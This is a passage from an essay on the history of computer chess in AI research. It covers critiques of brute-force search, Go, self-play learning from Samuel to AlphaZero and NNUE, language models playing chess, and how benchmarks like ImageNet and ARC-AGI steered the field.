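The race to beat Kasparov affected how people spent their time. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's book on the match, Jason Collins notes the enormous amount of work that went into Deep Blue's openings and evaluation function. He believes a far less finely tuned machine would have beaten Kasparov or his successor within a few more years. Since PC programs reached Kasparov's 1997 level in about 2006, much of that work probably brought IBM's victory forward by less than a decade.

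McCarthy's complaint about secrecy is harder to judge. Ensmenger says that IBM never explained Deep Blue's workings to researchers' satisfaction, and suggests that competition and prize money were partly to blame. During the match, IBM refused to show Kasparov the machine's logs. McDermott thought this was reasonable, because reading them would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov talked strategy with his assistants. That reason applied only during the match, but Hsu described the chips in 1999, and the team later published a detailed account of the search and evaluation. Ensmenger also describes home-computer hobbyists who shared code freely. Secrecy probably slowed the spread of some ideas, especially commercial ones, without keeping the main methods hidden for long.

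### The work that nobody did

At the 1991 panel, Schaeffer complained that computer chess had made little progress on search guided by knowledge and had neglected error analysis and programming tools. With the right tool, he said, a programmer could do days of work in minutes. He believed that a community committed to research would already have addressed many of these problems, and he called most work at the time "engineering, not science". He thought even the custom chips mainly showed how much programmers valued speed.

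Other chess researchers agreed. Levinson said the brute-force model had been so successful that "little else has been tried". In *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (1997), Marsland and Björnsson wrote that acquiring and using knowledge had received less attention than search. Ensmenger quotes Donskoy and Schaeffer as regretting that the field was "given such a powerful idea so early in its formative stages".

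These people knew the field well, and specialists are rarely so hard on their own subject. But some of them had alternatives to promote. Levinson's remark also goes too far, since Berliner, Botvinnik and Wilkins had all tried other approaches. Schaeffer's list is good evidence of what programmers neglected, but not of what they would have found. In a later article on poker, quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, he and Graham Kendall wrote that the alternative AI approaches to chess had been "largely ineffective".

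In a forum discussion that the wiki also quotes, the chess programmer Anthony Cozzie was blunter. He wrote that nobody was stopping McCarthy from applying for a grant and writing a different sort of program, and that fly races don't stop people from studying their own flies. He also argued that the brain does far more computation than a chess program when it matches a position against hundreds of thousands of remembered ones. That would undermine McCarthy's claim that people play chess with much less computation, but nobody knows how to measure the brain's computation in the same units as a program's.

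Cozzie was right that people were free to experiment, and some did. McCarthy himself listed Michie, Ivan Bratko, Alen Shapiro and Wilkins among those who had used chess to study intelligence, and complained that the book he was reviewing ignored them because they weren't trying to win tournaments. Ensmenger's conclusion that computer chess produced little fundamental theory does not account for ID3, which began with a chess problem Michie had set. But researchers still had an incentive to build programs that won, because a graduate student with a slow, interesting program had to explain why it lost.

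Frey rejected the whole complaint. He thought AI should learn from computer chess, where competition had shown what worked, instead of expecting chess programmers to adopt AI's methods. He and Schaeffer had different ideas about what made the work scientific. Frey cared that programmers tested their ideas against opponents and accepted the results, while Schaeffer wanted to know why a program won or lost. A field can be very good at testing programs and still neglect to explain their results. Ten years after the panel, Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, called work on computer games "one of the most successful and visible results of AI research". This praise is consistent with his complaint, because tournaments reward success and visibility.

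McCarthy wanted to keep the competitions but change what they rewarded. In 1989 he suggested that judges pick critical positions and see which program found the answer after examining the fewest other positions. In 1997 he proposed a tournament on identical personal computers with one second per move. He was confident that programs could play at champion level with far less computation than Deep Blue used, and the Stockfish experiments proved him right, cutting the number of positions examined by a factor of more than 100,000. But programmers reached that efficiency largely through ordinary competition between engines, which he had blamed for holding the science back. They relied mostly on better pruning and massive testing, and did not teach programs to divide the board as people do.

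### From chess programs to the rest of AI

The broader charge rests mainly on Ensmenger's comparison of chess with the fruit fly, which drew geneticists towards mapping chromosomes and away from embryology. He takes from Kohler the idea that the choice of an experimental subject is never neutral. Ensmenger argues that AI researchers adopted chess partly for its prestige, ratings and tournaments. Minimax suited chess, so deep search flourished, while other problems and techniques received less attention.

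The argument works well within computer chess, where minimax with deep search did displace most of its rivals. To apply to AI as a whole, it needs an equivalent of embryology, a subject that shrank because its researchers or money went to chess. Language and computer vision are the obvious candidates, but both were far larger than chess at the 1977 IJCAI conference. Chess was also poorly funded, so it can hardly have deprived the rest of AI of much money.

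Computer chess was a small part of AI, but it could still have influenced the field through its methods. If it had, AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s should have turned towards deep search and away from specialized knowledge, as computer chess did. Instead they built expert systems, which Ensmenger himself contrasts with minimax because they depended on knowledge of a particular domain.

Chess might also have led AI researchers to treat research as a contest. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) instead trace that habit to a shared set of handwritten characters in the 1960s, government-backed evaluations in the 1980s and the Netflix Prize in the 2000s. Two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected the characters by having 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. When they tried another team's published method on these characters, its accuracy fell from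 78.4 to 19.6 percent. Orr and Kang say that other cases mattered too, so they haven't ruled out an influence from chess. But character recognition researchers had a strong reason of their own to compare methods on the same data.

Even if chess had steered AI, that alone would not prove it did harm. Work on the fruit fly steered genetics and produced chromosome maps. According to Ensmenger, interest in the fly faded once mapping became routine, then revived when geneticists brought wild varieties into the laboratory to study populations. He wrote in 2011 that computer chess "had no such second act", but six years later AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself.

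### Was it a hollow victory?

Ensmenger reports that the sociologist Harry Collins called the triumph of chess computers a "hollow victory", because AI had strayed from its original aim of modelling human intelligence directly. That criticism is fair by Simon's standard but not by Shannon's. Shannon never required a machine to think as people do, so AI had no single original aim to stray from.

It is also doubtful that chess caused the change. In his defence of Deep Blue, McDermott pointed out that most speech-recognition systems relied on hidden Markov models, which calculate how likely a given series of words is to have produced a given series of sounds. Speech researchers adopted this method, which no listener is aware of using, without the incentive of chess tournaments.

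McDermott gave this example to show that introspection is a bad guide to how thinking works. When people said that grandmasters don't examine 200 million move sequences a second, he would ask them how they knew. He also defended progress by small steps, and said it was more satisfying to live on "solid but unglamorous results" than to wait for a breakthrough. This is a good answer to people who said Deep Blue's methods could not count as AI, but a weaker one to Schaeffer, who accepted small steps and thought most of these led only to faster chess programs.

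Michie defended chess research in a 1981 interview quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki. He called the scientific study of computer chess the most important scientific study in the world, and compared it to Morgan's work on flies during the First World War. He expected it to prepare the way for "knowledge engineering", putting human expertise into programs.

In a lecture in Edmonton in May 1989, just after the world championship there, Michie (1989) discussed brute-force chess alongside problems in other sciences. His topics included machine strategies that people can't necessarily explain, limits on the theories people can construct, and the prediction of proteins. If some scientific problems have solutions too complicated for anyone to grasp, a machine that finds answers without an intelligible theory is valuable. Thompson's endgame databases, which give answers but no rules, were an early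 example. This is a real defence of brute force, but it means giving up Simon and McCarthy's hope that a successful chess program would help people understand thinking.

### Elephants and chess

Ensmenger also cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks as believing that AI's obsession with games in general was the more basic problem. But *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) hardly discusses games. Brooks remarks that it would be unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it doesn't play chess.

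Brooks argued against the idea that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols supplied by a separate perception system. He wrote that traditional AI researchers showed sophisticated reasoning in "rather impoverished domains" and hoped it would carry over to richer ones. He preferred to start with simple behaviour that worked reliably in messy surroundings. His robot Allen had three layers of control. The lowest kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Allen could head for a distant spot without a central plan because the lowest layer kept steering it around obstacles.

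Brooks supported this approach with an argument from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, but people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. He concluded that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about in them. But how long an ability took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer.

Chess fits Brooks's description of an impoverished domain very well. Its positions are exact, nothing moves between turns, and Deep Blue needed a person to move its pieces. But Brooks made the same criticism of AI planning and of vision researchers who wanted a complete symbolic description of a scene, and neither group was working on chess. If he was right, chess was one example of a mistake that AI researchers were making anyway. Brooks also thought simplified problems had led AI astray, whereas McCarthy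 thought the field needed more of them, so their arguments can't be combined into a single case against chess.

### Would Go have served AI better?

Several critics thought AI had picked the wrong game. Wilkins told the 1991 panel that Go had all the advantages of chess, with simpler rules and more complex reasoning. He expected a successful Go program would have to plan, search for ways to reach particular goals and reason visually. He also expected the game to encourage machine learning. McCarthy believed that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary" for Go, which can offer up to 361 moves in a position. The 1998 panel chaired by Nau suggested Go and poker as future challenges. Ensmenger thinks AI might have had a very different research agenda if researchers had chosen Go early on.

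Go was difficult for computers partly because it has so many possible moves, but also because programmers lacked anything as useful as counting pieces to tell them who was ahead. Even with 361 moves a turn, a machine that examined 40 billion positions with perfect move ordering could search about eight plies. Belle searched that deep when it played master-level chess, although eight plies cover a smaller part of a Go game, which is much longer.

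Go programmers found a way round this in the 2000s. Their programs scored a position by playing many quick, partly random games from there to the end and averaging the results, then searched more deeply where the results looked promising. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote programs for both chess and Go, saw no significant difference between this and the selective alpha-beta search of modern chess programs. In remarks collected by the Chessprogramming wiki, he said that Go programmers had successfully adopted the "simple, brute force methods" of chess, and that their programs would eventually surpass people. The programs that surpassed people, from 2016 onwards, also used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

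Wilkins was therefore right that Go would encourage machine learning. McCarthy was wrong that a strong program would have to divide the board, at least by a method that programmers had to discover and write in. Go did push researchers towards a more general technique. Playing a position out to the end requires only the rules, so it can work where nobody knows how to write an evaluation function.

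Go is much less likely to have produced these results in 1960 or 1970, because random playouts and neural networks both need a great deal of computing. Without them, early Go programs would have been very weak for decades, and Shannon wanted a problem that was not too hard to solve.

Go programmers would have faced the same temptations. As Fotland said, most of the work on a game program went into knowledge of that one game. If AI researchers had favoured Go in 1985, a programmer with a tournament the following year could have gained more by adding rules about Go than by starting to develop a method that learned them.

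## Did programs that learn change the verdict?

Ensmenger's remark that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly, had no "second act" was accurate when he made it in 2011. Chess programmers were still refining hand-written evaluation functions and alpha-beta search. Ensmenger noted that the best Go programs played only as well as an advanced amateur. By 2019, programs that had taught themselves led in both chess and Go. But their method came from work on checkers, backgammon and Go, so it isn't clear how much credit chess deserves.

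### Two games that came first

Self-play learning is nearly as old as computer chess. Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program at IBM and described it in a 1959 paper. The program's evaluation function was a weighted sum of features, like Shannon's, but the program set most of the weights itself by playing against a copy. For each position, the learning copy, Alpha, compared the score its formula gave directly with the score it got by searching ahead. The second score is usually more reliable, so Alpha adjusted its weights to bring the first closer to it. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during a game. If Alpha proved stronger, Beta copied Alpha's weights and they played again.

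Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of play the program was better at checkers than he was. But he had chosen the features himself and didn't let the program change the weight for being ahead in pieces.

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable weights can capture combinations of features that nobody has specified. His backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned from the differences between its successive estimates of the chance of winning. If the network gave White a 60 percent chance, and then 70 percent after the next move, Tesauro's method raised the first estimate slightly. At the end of the game the actual result replaced the last estimate, so wins and losses gradually changed the estimates for earlier positions too. A version that started with little more than a description of the board played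 about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from experts' moves. With some hand-made features and 1.5 million practice games, TD-Gammon came close to the best players in the world.

Several people tried similar methods in chess, with less success. In the late 1990s a program called KnightCap raised its rating on an internet server from 1650 to 2150 in about 300 games, but it started with sensible piece values and learned mostly from games against people. In 2015 Matthew Lai's Giraffe, which learned through self-play, reached roughly the level of an International Master, but by then hand-tuned engines were far stronger than any person.

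Chess is harder to learn this way for at least two reasons. When a backgammon program plays against itself, the dice force it into new positions, while two copies of a chess program can keep playing similar games. Chess positions are also difficult to judge without searching, because a small change can alter the result. In Berliner's pawn ending, one extra pawn on each side turned a win into a draw.

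### Go left programmers little choice

Chess programs could do without learning because the knowledge programmers wrote into them by hand worked well enough. According to the book *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful rules of thumb for Go. Go programs had to learn from game records or by playing against themselves.

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, added neural networks to the tree search that Go programmers already used. DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it through self-play. A second network learned to estimate who would win. The search used the first network to choose which moves to explore, and scored positions by combining the second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest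 players, 4–1. The Computer History Museum treats Deep Blue's match as the milestone of an era of hand-written rules and search, and AlphaGo's as the milestone of an era of neural networks.

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and no playouts. It began with random moves, and after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

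### How AlphaZero learned chess

The chess version followed two months later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same method and nearly all the same settings. It started from the rules and a neural network with random weights.

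For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). A tree search then explores the position many times, one line at a time. At each step it follows the move with the highest priority. In the form DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero, the priority is:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, and n is how often the search has tried it. N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

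Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and c is 1.5. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its priority is 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21. The network gives move B a probability of only 0.02, and the search has never tried it. If an untried move's value counts as 0, B's priority is 0.30, so the search tries B next. If B turns out to be worth −0.5, its priority drops to about −0.35 and the search goes back to better moves.

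Unlike the filters in the old selective programs, AlphaZero's search never permanently rules out a legal move, though it may not examine a winning sacrifice for a long time.

The program improves by repeating four steps:

1. It plays a game against itself, searching before each move and favouring the moves that the search visited most.
2. It stores each position with the share of visits that each move received.
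3. When the game ends, it adds the result to every position: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict those visits and results better, and the new network plays the next games.

The training step reduces this quantity, where z is the result, v is the network's value, π is a move's share of the visits and p is the network's probability for it:

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + a penalty for large weights

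In a position with three moves, the network might give them probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent, while the search spends 70, 20 and 10 percent of its visits on them. The second term is then 1.14. If training changes the probabilities to 60, 25 and 15 percent, the term falls to 0.82, close to its minimum here of 0.80. If the network had valued the position at 0.2 and the player to move won, the first term is 0.64, and training also raises the value towards 1.

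This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to predict what the search would find, and the next search starts from better predictions. Samuel's Alpha had used search in much the same way, to correct its own evaluation function. AlphaGo Zero had also kept something like Samuel's Beta, since a new network replaced the best one so far only after winning 55 percent of their games. AlphaZero dropped that test and kept updating one network. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities so that self-play kept reaching new positions, as the dice ensure in backgammon.

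AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to generate the training games. One such chip would have needed more than two years to generate them.

### The match with Stockfish

The fully trained AlphaZero then played 100 games against the version of Stockfish that had won the main computer championship in 2016.

| AlphaZero's colour | Won | Drawn | Lost |
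|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Black | 3 | 47 | 0 |

A score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. In twelve more 100-game matches, each starting from a common human opening, AlphaZero won 290 games, drew 886 and lost 24.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the match conditions made the result hard to interpret. Each side had exactly one minute a move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves and use it on critical ones. It had barely been tested with as many as 64 search threads. Its one-gigabyte transposition table was far too small, holding about 100 million entries while Stockfish examined around 4.2 billion positions a move. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors, and there is no agreed way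 to equalize such different hardware.

DeepMind answered most of these objections in a longer paper in *Science* in 2018. This time Stockfish had a 32-gigabyte table and three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero still won, with 155 wins, six losses and 839 draws in 1,000 games, a lead of about 50 rating points. The smaller margin supports the critics' view that the first match overstated AlphaZero's lead, although slower games also tend to produce more draws.

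DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers used the published description of its method to build Leela Chess Zero, and people around the world donated computer time for its self-play games. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a study of how AI changed professional chess, dates Leela's victory over the best conventional engine to 2019. This victory is stronger evidence for the method than DeepMind's own matches, because outsiders built the program and others ran the tournament.

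### A small network inside Stockfish

Leela's success could have meant that alpha-beta search was finished in chess. Stockfish's developers showed that its weak point had been the hand-written evaluation.

Their solution came from shogi, for which the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu designed a network in 2018 that was small enough to run millions of times a second on an ordinary processor. He called it NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. In the chess version, the inputs are true-or-false statements that combine the square of a player's king with the square of one other piece, such as "my king is on g1 and a black knight is on f4". With 64 king squares, ten kinds of other piece and 64 squares for each, there are 40,960 of these statements, but at most 30 are true at once.

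The first layer of the network adds up a set of numbers for each true fact about the position. When a knight moves, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one set of numbers and adds another instead of starting again. Zobrist's method for indexing positions used the same shortcut in 1970. The program recalculates a player's half of the sum only when that player's king moves, and the network's later layers are tiny.

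Another shogi programmer, Hisayori Noda, adapted the design to chess, and Stockfish began using it in August 2020. The program now searched fewer positions a second, but it gained roughly 80 to 100 rating points in the developers' tests. The first networks learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's searches produced with the old evaluation function, so they indirectly drew on decades of human chess knowledge, whereas AlphaZero had learned from nothing. Later networks also learned from Leela's data.

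Stockfish's developers completely removed its hand-written evaluation in early 2024. Sutton's "bitter lesson" that learned knowledge eventually beats hand-written knowledge therefore held for evaluation in chess, about 27 years after Deep Blue. Stockfish still uses the search that chess programmers had developed.

### How much credit does chess deserve?

Very little of AlphaZero's method came from chess. Silver and colleagues say they had devised the algorithm for Go. They also thought chess suited their networks less well than Go, because pawns move only forwards, castling differs between kingside and queenside, and a queen can cross the board in one move.

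That made chess a good test of whether the method was general. A program that won only at Go might have depended on something peculiar to Go. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. The result was convincing because decades of work that had led only to faster chess programs had made Stockfish a strong benchmark.

Silver and colleagues also describe AlphaZero's concentration on promising lines as arguably closer to human play and to what Shannon had proposed. The type of program Shannon called Type B did win in the end, with a filter it learned for itself, but long after most chess programmers had abandoned the idea.

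This gives some support to the critics in the 1991 panel, who thought brute force had crowded out work on learning. Samuel had shown that a program could improve its own evaluation, but for decades few people seriously tried this in chess. Something like Giraffe might have come earlier, but the computers of the 1990s were far too slow to produce AlphaZero. Ensmenger puts the speed of Deep Blue's 30 main processors at about 11 billion operations a second. The TPUs that generated AlphaZero's games could together perform about 40 million times as many. The comparison is crude, because a TPU's operations are simpler and the figure for Deep Blue leaves out its chess chips, but correcting for these differences would not close the gap.

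The method soon spread beyond board games. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, did the same for mathematical proof. Its positions are unfinished proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and its moves are proof steps. A network proposes steps and estimates how promising each position is, a tree search explores them, and Lean checks whether the proof is complete. Successful proofs then become training data. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and together with a second program for geometry it reached silver-medal standard.

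A proof has no opponent, so AlphaProof couldn't get an endless supply of suitable problems just by playing against itself. DeepMind had a language model translate existing problems into millions of formal statements. A proof also has unlimited possible next steps, so a language model has to suggest them. AlphaProof clearly builds on AlphaZero, but the method developed from earlier work on Go, backgammon and checkers. Chess was one of the games DeepMind used to show that the method worked in more than one game.

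There is a stronger case that chess itself became useful to AI research again in studies of what neural networks learn. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined AlphaZero's network at different stages of training and found signals for human concepts such as material and king safety. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that Leela's network represents future moves even when it runs without search. They could predict its best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 percent accuracy in selected positions. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people and taught some of them to four grandmasters, who then solved more positions involving those ideas than they had before.

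These studies use chess for basic science, as McCarthy wanted, though they examine machines rather than human thinking. Chess became useful to research again partly because researchers asked new questions.

### Does general ability bring chess skill?

Simon and Hofstadter both expected success at chess to go with general intelligence. If chess depends on general intelligence, a program that is good at many other things should also play chess well. Researchers can test this with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any written task.

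Language models at first played chess very badly. In about 2024 Maxim Saplin had various models each play 30 games against a program that picked legal moves at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves, but they saw no record of earlier moves. They won no games, whereas White wins about one in ten games between two random players. Most of the draws came from reaching the 200-move limit.

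The way people presented the game greatly affected how well language models played. In 2023 programmers found that an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received could play at a rating of about 1800 if they gave it the moves in standard notation. The chat version of GPT-4 played much worse.

The results improved with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *LLM Chess* (2025), which Saplin co-wrote, found a clear gap between these and other models, though many models still struggled to finish a game. Saplin reports in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player by September 2025.

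In August 2025 Google's data-science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play each other. Eight models played a knockout chess tournament, receiving each position as text and using no chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 in the final, according to Chess.com's *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. The Spectator's chess column described the models as "out of their depth".

The knockout was mainly for show. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised a separate ranking based on more than a hundred games between every pair of models, while Chessdom quotes the organizers as saying they had run more than 40. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had moved to the top, well ahead of Google's previous generation. He also argues that language models play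 by pattern recognition and "intuition", as people do, because their written reasoning mentions pawn structure and king safety. This is weak evidence about how they play, since a model can write about king safety without choosing its move for that reason.

Ranking language models against each other also doesn't show how they compare with people. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 new positions, each with a single best move. When it appeared that December, the best model scored below 40 percent. Five people, rated from 1700 to 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two best got 75 percent right, and the others got between 40 and 50 percent. The people happened to get a slightly harder selection, so the best model was probably a little behind the weakest of them.

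In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen at Princeton published ratings of language models in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Each model played 32 complete games against engines of known strength. The ratings use the scale of the website Lichess, where new players start at 1500 and the median grandmaster has 2730 for fast games. The table includes one of the engines for comparison.

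| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, limited to 100 positions a move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 |

With only 32 games, the margin of error is probably more than 100 points, and the choice of test can matter far more. *ChessBench* (2026), an AI-written summary of another set of ratings, gives Gemini-3.1-Pro only 1149 and attributes much of the weakness to illegal moves. The summary is a poor source, but a difference of about a thousand points is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any single rating. Newer models, such as the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families, may play better.

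General ability does seem to bring some chess skill. In about two years, general-purpose models went from failing to beat random moves to playing better than most online players. Some of this improvement may come from training on chess itself, especially now that Google publishes a chess ranking, but outsiders can't tell how much. The models also play very inefficiently. GPT-5.6-Sol often cost the Princeton team more than $15 a game, and it played about as well as Stockfish does after examining 100 positions, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a millisecond.

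### A language model with a chess network inside

Training a language model specifically on chess has not reliably closed the gap. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes C1-4B, a model with four billion adjustable weights that chose the right move in 48.1 percent of test positions, more than the larger model that had taught it. But it lost all 32 of its games in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests. On ordinary positions, it avoided a serious mistake on only 38.8 percent of its moves. At that rate it would make about 24 serious mistakes in a 40-move game, compared with four or five for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

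Programs that do nothing but chess can also solve puzzles better than much larger programs. For *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a model with 25 million weights only on positions and their best moves. It beat C1-4B, which is 160 times as large, on puzzles covering 20 themes.

The Princeton team instead joined the two kinds of program. Their model, Queen, connects a small general language model to Leela's network through extra layers, which let the language model use Leela's internal representation of the board as it writes. The team first trained these layers on questions whose answers a computer could check, such as which pieces stand on a file or what a knight attacks after a given series of moves.

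They then used a version of AlphaZero's loop in which the search result is a written explanation. Queen names three promising moves and explains the position after each one. A second language model combines the three explanations into one for the original position. If Stockfish rates the new line above Queen's first attempt, the explanation becomes training data. Seven rounds raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster. One round lowered it from 2539 to 2434, but with 32 games a round, a drop of that size could easily be chance. Unlike AlphaZero, Queen relied on an outside program, Stockfish, to select its training data.

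Leela's network supplies most of the chess skill. Without any search, it rates 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). That is 290 points above Queen, which implies an expected score of about 84 percent against it. Some playing strength is lost when the language model puts Leela's assessment of a position into words.

Novaknown also reports that removing Leela's network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, because the language model alone rates 514. That figure compares two different stages of training, since Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network before the seven rounds began, when the complete model was rated 1,782. The 514 is also probably the lowest rating their test can give. C1-4B got exactly 514 for losing every game, and so did a version of Queen that kept Leela's network but skipped the training on board questions.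 The language model needed both the network and the training in how to read it.

Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. On a scale of 1 to 5 for using chess concepts correctly, GPT-5.6-Sol gave Queen's explanations 2.76 and its own 3.61. The gap may be exaggerated because Sol was judging its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board. If one round of training includes an invented pattern, the next can repeat it.

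The researchers also tried starting the loop with written templates instead of explanations from a large language model. They filled in the templates using the features of Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, which its developers had deleted. After three rounds this version was rated 2497, against 2346 for the main version at the same point. Stockfish no longer needed those rules to choose moves, but they still helped a program learn to explain its moves.

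## Do today's benchmarks steer research as chess did?

Researchers now compare AI systems on hundreds of benchmarks, which are shared tasks with an agreed score, and chess is one of them. No current benchmark is as famous as chess was in 1997. But at least one later benchmark, the image-recognition contest ImageNet, changed what AI researchers worked on far more than chess seems to have done.

### Five features of chess

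Five features helped make chess a flagship benchmark, one that a field and the public treat as the main sign of the field's progress. A rating put a program's strength in one number, hobbyists could afford to enter, contests were public, the game had prestige, and there was a human champion to beat. The table shows which of these features four later candidates share. The entries on prestige are rough judgements.

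| Feature | ImageNet | Coding tests | ARC-AGI | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Error rate | Share of tasks solved | Share of tasks solved | Only for exam questions |
| Cheap entry | Yes, at first | Cheap to enter, costly to win | Yes, in the prize contest | Cheap to enter, costly to win |
| Public contests | 2010–2017 | Programming contests | Yearly, with prizes | Olympiads |
| Public prestige | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
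| Human to beat | No champion | Top contest programmers | Ordinary people | Mathematicians |

ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs. It was the basis for a contest, dated to 2010–2017 by the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), in which entrants wrote programs to name what new photographs showed. SWE-bench, a well-known coding test from 2023, gives a model a problem reported in a real software project, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix.

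The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test how well a system solves puzzles unlike any it has seen. Of today's benchmarks, it has the closest thing to a chess tournament. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 contest, which used the second version of the test. The winner scored 24 percent at a cost of 20 cents a task, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes strict limits on how much computing contest entries may use, a rule like the one McCarthy had wanted for chess.

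In the third version (Chollet, 2026), players explore small turn-based games without instructions and have to work out the goal themselves. People could solve all of the games. Leading AI systems scored 0.26 percent when the test opened in March (ARC Prize, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later reached 0.43 percent. These scores are a poor guide to current systems, because ARC Prize has since tested the much newer GPT-6 Astra.

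Ensmenger attributed much of chess's influence on researchers to its prestige. ImageNet had little prestige outside computer science and no human champion, yet it affected research more than any other test in the table. A score that many researchers can try to improve seems to influence their work more than a test's fame does.

### Two contests that changed the field

Benchmarks became central to AI through speech recognition. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a new kind of contest in 1985, in which teams' programs would transcribe recordings they had never processed. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods.

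DARPA's first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively. Chess programmers had learned a similar lesson from brute force, but their tournaments had little effect on the rest of AI. DARPA's contests, however, came with research money and soon spread to other subjects.

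ImageNet had an even larger effect. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable weights instead of 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics cards.

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches to machine learning. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply from 2013. Papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level in number, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson argue that when researchers need a record score to publish, their safest choice is to make small improvements to the leading method. Chess programmers who sped up their move generators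 before the next tournament had made the same choice.

The paper counts show that research narrowed, but not how much benchmarks contributed. Graphics cards, large datasets and money from Google and Facebook arrived at about the same time, and Koch and Peterson give weight to all of them. Many researchers also switched because neural networks worked better.

ImageNet had also broken an earlier consensus against deep learning. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks that without a striking result on a test everyone understood, the field might have taken many more years to accept it.

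The scores researchers chose to report also mattered. Early machine-learning papers often plotted a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from, so researchers got credit for methods that needed little data. Koch and Peterson found that tables showing only accuracy had largely replaced these plots. McCarthy had made a similar complaint about how tournaments judged chess programs.

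### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers had concentrated on the same tests. They used records from Papers With Code, a website that lists which papers use which datasets, to study 133 research communities between 2015 and 2020. Each community worked on one kind of task, such as recognizing faces.

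For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for inequality. If a community uses n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times it uses dataset i, and x̄ is the average, then:

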